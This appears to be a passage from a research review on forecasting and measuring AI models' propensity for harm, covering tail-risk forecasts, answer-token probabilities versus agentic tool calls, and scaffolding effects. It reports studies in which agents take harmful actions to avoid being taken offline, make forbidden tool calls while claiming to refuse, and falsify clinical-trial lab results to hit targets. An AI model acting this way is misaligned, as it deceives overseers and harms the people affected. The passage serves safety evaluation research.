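Jones and colleagues' forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method assuming a log-normal distribution was wrong by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method,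 which matters because underestimates are the worse mistake for safety.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling instead of the fixed sentence and counted the responses that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts were closer, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, keyword matching is a crude way to identify harmful responses, since a safety warning may contain the keyword too.

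They also applied the method to system prompts. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, with each one, to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When no system prompt in the smaller test set produced a probability above 0.5, forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average. A developer could use such a forecast to guess whether some customer's system prompt will lead the model to choose a bad answer, though not necessarily to take a bad action.

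*Estimating Tail Risks* uses its estimated harm probabilities, so it doesn't need a fixed sentence. It also doesn't fit a line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a harm probability above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. For example, if 1% of test prompts have a harm probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too.

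The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was an easy test. If they split the paraphrases at random, as the paper suggests, most of the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already in the 30%. The method also can't predict a harm probability above the highest already observed, whereas Jones and colleagues' straight line is meant to predict such probabilities.

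In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model's response to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to the highest scores among 250 prompts, and the forecast for another 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

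Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance in which prompts end up in the test set tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The true pattern may be a curve rather than a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the test results describes only the ordinary prompts, so analyzing them more carefully won't correct the forecast.

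Their solution is to make the model's risk easier to forecast. They split the training prompts at random into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast the risk of the worst prompts in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. Only changes that lower a prompt's risk count, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. On two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.3 in the median case, which means the error itself fell by a little under half.

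The deployed-system view can overlook the role of the weights. For a fixed population of prompts and a fixed way of scoring them, the shape of the upper tail of the scores is a property of the model, and training can change it. But the tail is defined only for a given population of prompts.

### How safety documents word limits on propensity

Developers' rules about model behaviour tend to be outright prohibitions. Lynch and colleagues judge Gemini's sabotage by Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, because Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The passages they quote prohibit secret sabotage and attempts to deceive the people in charge, and call for the same behaviour whether or not anyone is watching. The passages don't specify a maximum rate, a population of prompts or a decoding setting.

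CSET describes a duty in the EU's code of practice to consider propensities as a source of risk, but that duty doesn't set a limit on them either.

An outright prohibition makes sense as an aim for training, but no test can show that a model sampling from its raw distribution meets it, because the probability of a forbidden response is almost never exactly zero. In OpenAI's replay study, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. That figure is roughly how common a behaviour had to be for them to expect to detect it, not how much of it they would tolerate.

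A testable limit would have to be much more specific. It might require that a named judge find fewer than one harmful response in 100,000 over a random sample of last month's conversations, with the product's own system prompt, filters and sampling settings. A developer could test that by replaying conversations, but this method could not test a limit of one in a million.

A product could meet such a limit and still have a 28% chance of responding harmfully to prompts like the worst paraphrase in the table, as long as users rarely sent them. If one prompt in every 100,000 were of this kind, these prompts would add only 2.8 harmful responses per million. But anyone who discovered the wording could send it as often as they liked, so a regulator worried about deliberate misuse would need a separate limit for the worst prompt.

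## Whether answer-token probabilities carry over to actions taken through tools

An AI agent with access to a company's mail can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by sending a confidential file to the wrong address. To estimate how likely this is, a tester can run the agent in a simulated office hundreds of times and have a judge read the logs. The tester could instead describe the dilemma in a few lines, offer the model two answers labelled A and B, and read the probabilities of the two letters. This takes one run of the model and no judge, but it is useful only if these probabilities predict what the agent does.

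Jaipersaud and Creager compare the two methods in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). Their preprint covers only one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 2024, so its figures may not hold for current systems.

### Losing a goal or doing harm

In each dilemma, the model must either cause harm to achieve a goal or refuse and fail to achieve it. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 dilemmas.

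Jaipersaud and Creager read the model's decision in two ways. For a forced choice, they compare the scores of the two letters and ignore every other token. If $z_h$ is the score of the letter for the harm and $z_r$ the score of the letter for refusal, the answer-token probability of harm is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_h - z_r)}}$$

They average this over five wordings of the question and both orders of the options, because models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. For free responses, they sample text or tool calls, and a judge labels each one as the harm, a refusal that accepts the loss, or neither. "Neither" includes safe alternatives and passing the decision to a human, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

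In the forced choices, the answer-token probability tends to rise with the importance of the goal and fall with the severity of the harm. The researchers separately asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was worse, and used the answers to rate the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Together, these ratings explained 56% of the variation in the gap between the letters' scores on dilemmas left out of the fit. Goals alone explained 23% and harms alone 30%. The probabilities therefore vary systematically, as they would if a stable trait lay behind them, though nearly half the variation has some other source.

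### From a letter to a tool call

The most direct test of whether answers predict actions has two stages. First, the model answers the forced choice with one letter, at temperature 0.7. Then, with that letter still in the context, a second message tells the model to call one of two tools, one to carry out the harm and one to decline, and that it may act on its answer or reconsider.

Let $w$ be the probability of the harmful letter, $q_1$ the probability of a harmful tool call after that letter, and $q_0$ the probability of a harmful call after the letter for refusal. Then

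$$P(\text{harmful call}) = w\,q_1 + (1 - w)\,q_0$$

The letters' scores give $w$ exactly. To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the researchers inserted each letter into the context themselves, because a model that nearly always refuses would rarely produce the harmful one. They collected five responses for each of ten versions of each dilemma, 12,600 in total. Three of the five followed a letter the model had drawn, and the other two followed inserted letters, one for each letter.

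After an inserted harmful letter, 2,483 of 2,520 responses called the harmful tool (98.5%). After an inserted refusal, 71 of 2,520 did (2.8%). Adjusting for the wording and order of the options gives $q_1 = 0.981$ and $q_0 = 0.034$, so

$$P(\text{harmful call}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

For example, a dilemma with a $w$ of 0.2 should lead to a harmful call about 22% of the time. Letting $q_1$ and $q_0$ differ between dilemmas barely improved the predictions. In this set-up, the answer-token probability is very nearly the probability of a harmful tool call.

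The set-up favours agreement, though. The two tools repeat the two options almost word for word. The model has nothing to investigate and no safe alternative to choose, and the prompt describes everything as a fictional sandbox. In 197 of the 252 dilemmas, the probability is close to 0 or 1, which leaves only 55 that could really test the line.

A bigger problem is that the model acted on whatever answer letter was already in the context, including answers it would almost never have given. In 62 dilemmas, the model almost never chose the harmful option on its own. Those dilemmas received 620 of the inserted harmful letters. Only 37 responses in the whole experiment departed from an inserted harmful letter, so even if all 37 came from these dilemmas, the model called the harmful tool at least 94% of the time. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*,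 found something similar in simple grid worlds, where agents' forced actions followed reasoning copied in from other decisions.

So the 98% is good evidence that this model sticks to an answer it has already given, but much weaker evidence that it would have made the same choice if it had been prompted to use the tools without answering first.

### The same dilemmas in a story

Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of the dilemmas in short fictional scenarios that state all the relevant facts. In one, an accreditation panel will take the model offline for ten minutes unless the panel receives certain evidence by 16:30, but the evidence contains proprietary model weights that no outsider is authorised to have.

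The forced choices shifted far toward refusal in the stories. On the fitted line, the gap between the two letters' scores in the story is 1.10 times the gap in the short version, minus 7.53. A dilemma with a 50% probability of harm in the short version would have about 0.05% in the story, and one would need 99.9% in the short version to have 50% in the story. The order of the dilemmas changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so the short version is a fair guide to which dilemmas are riskiest, though it gives a very poor estimate of the risk in the story.

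The researchers then kept the story and changed only how the model had to respond. The harm rate was 0.375 for a forced choice, 0.478 when the model described its next step in a sentence, and 0.738 when it had to issue one tool call from a list of five tools. To see where the increase came from, they split the rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decides}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decides})$$

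Here "decides" means that the model either does the harm or refuses and accepts the loss. The harm rate is how often the model decides times the share of those decisions that are harmful, which is 0.917 × 0.521 for free text and 0.869 × 0.849 for tool calls. With tools, the model decided slightly less often, but far more of its decisions were harmful.

Some of the gap may be due to the instructions. The free-text prompt explicitly gives the model the option to refuse or escalate, while the nearest equivalent in the tool prompt is a status setting inside a tool for finishing the task. Testing a tool prompt with an equally explicit option to refuse would show how much of the gap comes from the tools themselves.

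The number of options may matter too. A softmax computes the odds between two options from their scores alone, but adding a third option to the prompt changes the context, which changes those scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an option plainly worse than another routinely changed the odds between the original two. The odds between two actions may therefore differ when the model chooses between two letters and when it chooses from a list of five tools.

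### In a mailbox

In Anthropic's blackmail tests, models read a company's emails before acting. Jaipersaud and Creager imitate this with an eight-message mailbox for each of the 94 dilemmas. The model makes one tool call per turn, up to 16. In the easiest version, all the messages are open and a note identifies the harmful action as the only way to keep the goal. A harder version omits the note, so the model must infer the action from the messages. In the hardest version, the messages are closed, so the model must also find the facts. Each version ran 1,880 times.

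The table gives the averages for the 94 dilemmas and, in the last column, the results for the accreditation dilemma alone.

| Setting | Decides | Harmful, if it decides | Harmful overall | Accreditation dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, forced choice | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | under 0.1% |
| Story, free text | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Story, one tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% | 10 of 10 |
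| Mailbox, everything stated | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% | 10 of 20 |
| Mailbox, action to be inferred | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 7 of 20 |
| Mailbox, facts to be found too | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 1 of 20 |

The short two-option version of the accreditation dilemma gave a 0.84 probability of harm. That figure roughly predicted the tool call in the story but was badly wrong about the last mailbox. The forced choice in the story predicted almost no harm, yet every sampled sentence and tool call in the same story was harmful.

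The harm rate in the last mailbox was 2.8%, but the model refused in only about 13% of runs and decided nothing in 84%. In one run, it listed the inbox, opened a message about an internal security contact, and finished the task with a note that no action was needed, although the subject line of another listed message gave 16:30 as the time the adverse finding would close. Only 15 of the 1,880 runs were cut short by a limit on calls or length.

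The figure may not apply to a better model. Suppose a successor read its mail carefully enough to reach a decision in 77% of runs, as this model did when everything was stated, and still chose harm in 18% of those decisions. Its harm rate would be about 13.5%, nearly five times this model's, even though it resolved the dilemmas it noticed in the same way.

The model's decisions were also less often harmful when it had to find the facts itself, but this result is less certain. In 25 of the 94 dilemmas no run reached a decision, so the 18% comes from a different mix of dilemmas than the 59%. When the researchers allowed for other goals and harms giving different results, the confidence intervals for both drops in the share of decisions that were harmful included zero.

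The 25.4% for the middle version may be too high. One of the researchers relabelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 25, but on only six of the ten from that version. In three of the disputed runs, the judge had counted a polite request from the model as a threat.

### The probability of a whole run

To get the probability of harm in the mailbox, an engineer would have to add up the probabilities of all the runs that the judge counts as harmful:

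$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_{\text{harmful runs}} \; \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

As in the example of the deleted backups, $\pi$ is the probability of the model's action at each step, and $q$ is the probability of the environment's response. The model supplies only the $\pi$ factors.

In Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox, a program with fixed rules returns the messages and accepts or rejects each action, so every $q$ is 0 or 1 and all the randomness comes from the model. A real office adds randomness of its own, since a server may be down or a colleague may answer an email with a warning.

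To send the weights in the accreditation dilemma, the model needs the panel's address, the file's reference and a sender profile, which are in three separate messages. Suppose it opens each message with probability 0.6, regardless of which others it has opened, and then sends the file with probability 0.5. The probability of harm is 0.6³ × 0.5, or 10.8%. If the mail server also failed to return a message one time in ten and the model never tried again, the probability would fall to 7.9%, although the model's weights and decoding rule were unchanged.

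An answer-token probability is at best an estimate of the 0.5 probability for the decision itself. It doesn't measure whether the model will open the messages or whether the server will return them. Even the estimate of the decision can be wrong, because the model decides with a listing, three messages and its own earlier calls in its context, and the two-option question includes none of these.

An operator can also change $q$ on purpose by blocking dangerous calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without software that blocks forbidden tool calls. The models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate either way. This is not very surprising, because a model could learn of the block only when the software denied a call, and by then the attempt had already counted. Blocking reduces the harm done, but it can't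 affect what a model does before it sees any sign of the block.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira focus mainly on runs where a model refuses in its text but still makes the forbidden call. All six models did this at least occasionally. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but called tools to query and export clinical data with forbidden settings. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each request was authorised.

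Answer-token probabilities are measured on the text of the final reply, after all the tool calls have finished. A model can fetch patient records, read them, and then decline to pass them on. That is less harmful than handing them over, but someone who read only the reply would see only a refusal. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), open models likewise refused in their replies after they had issued the tool call.

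Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compare separate runs instead. They gave five open models the same 384 harmful requests, in fields such as finance and healthcare, once as plain chat and once with tools available. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

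| Model | Refuses in chat | Unsafe call, where it refused in chat | Unsafe call, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe tool calls less often on requests it refused in chat than on other requests. For Llama and Gemma, the rate was about half as high, so a refusal in chat gives some information about how the model will act. For Qwen3-14B, it gives very little. The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools also told the model which tools to use.

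Command R has the lowest rates of unsafe calls partly because it often calls no tool at all. Much the same explanation applies to the agent in the last mailbox. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for just 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal state that separates harmful requests from benign ones and is related to refusal in chat. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. Most of those runs then contained no tool call, rather than a safer one. Refusing in words and refraining from an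 action seem to rely on partly the same internal mechanisms in these models.

Training on refusals in text doesn't reliably fix this. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a pilot that trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with normal answers. In three cases, the training carried over to tool calls without disrupting the benign behaviour the researchers tested. In others it failed, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, stopped calling tools for benign requests too.

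### What scaffolds do to the question

A scaffold is software that lets a model act over several steps. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026 on the same safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. One scaffold (ReAct) alternates reasoning with actions, another uses several agents, and the third (map-reduce) splits the prompt among separate workers and combines their answers.

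The first two each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the program that split up the prompts unintentionally dropped the multiple-choice options from most workers' copies. Those workers answered an open question, and a final step converted their answers back into a choice.

Removing the answer options can by itself change how safe a model appears. On identical questions, open answers scored 4.8 points safer than multiple choice on a test of social bias and 19.6 points safer on a test of flattery. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while a judge model read the open answers. Tests that read answer-token probabilities always use the multiple-choice format, which hardly any deployed agent encounters.

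The averages also hide large differences between models. On the flattery test, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. This supports the deployed-system view, since no single correction for the scaffold would be right for both models. The tiny average effects of the other two scaffolds are some evidence against it. But none of these benchmarks gives the model a tool that could do damage, so they show how scaffolds affect answers, not harmful actions.

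### Choices that don't become motives

People who infer a model's preferences from forced choices often want to know what it would pursue if nobody offered it a choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its answers. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit, so the preferences were highly consistent.

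The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges preferred entries written for an outcome the model had ranked high over entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted to, since entries written after a plain appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time.

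When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no sponsor. The consequences affected the models' work, but the ranking from the forced choices didn't predict how. In Jaipersaud and Creager's two-stage test, by contrast, the model chose between two actions and then performed one of the same two. A probability read from that choice applies to those actions, and there is little reason to expect it to measure a general motive.

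A model's expressed preferences can also fail to predict its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predictions based on models' earlier expressed preferences with their choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves complicate the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while the errors for partners and the environment varied by game and model.

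A model's moral judgments are an even worse guide to how it will act. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models office tasks with a performance target that they often could not meet honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and models often judged their own runs unethical afterwards. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model may break a rule it can identify.

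Like PropensityBench scores, Li and colleagues' rates cover many situations. The researchers ran every version of their 40 scenarios once per model, at temperature 0. A company whose work resembled the clinical trial scenario would therefore have to run it many times, at its own settings, to learn how often its agent would falsify a record.
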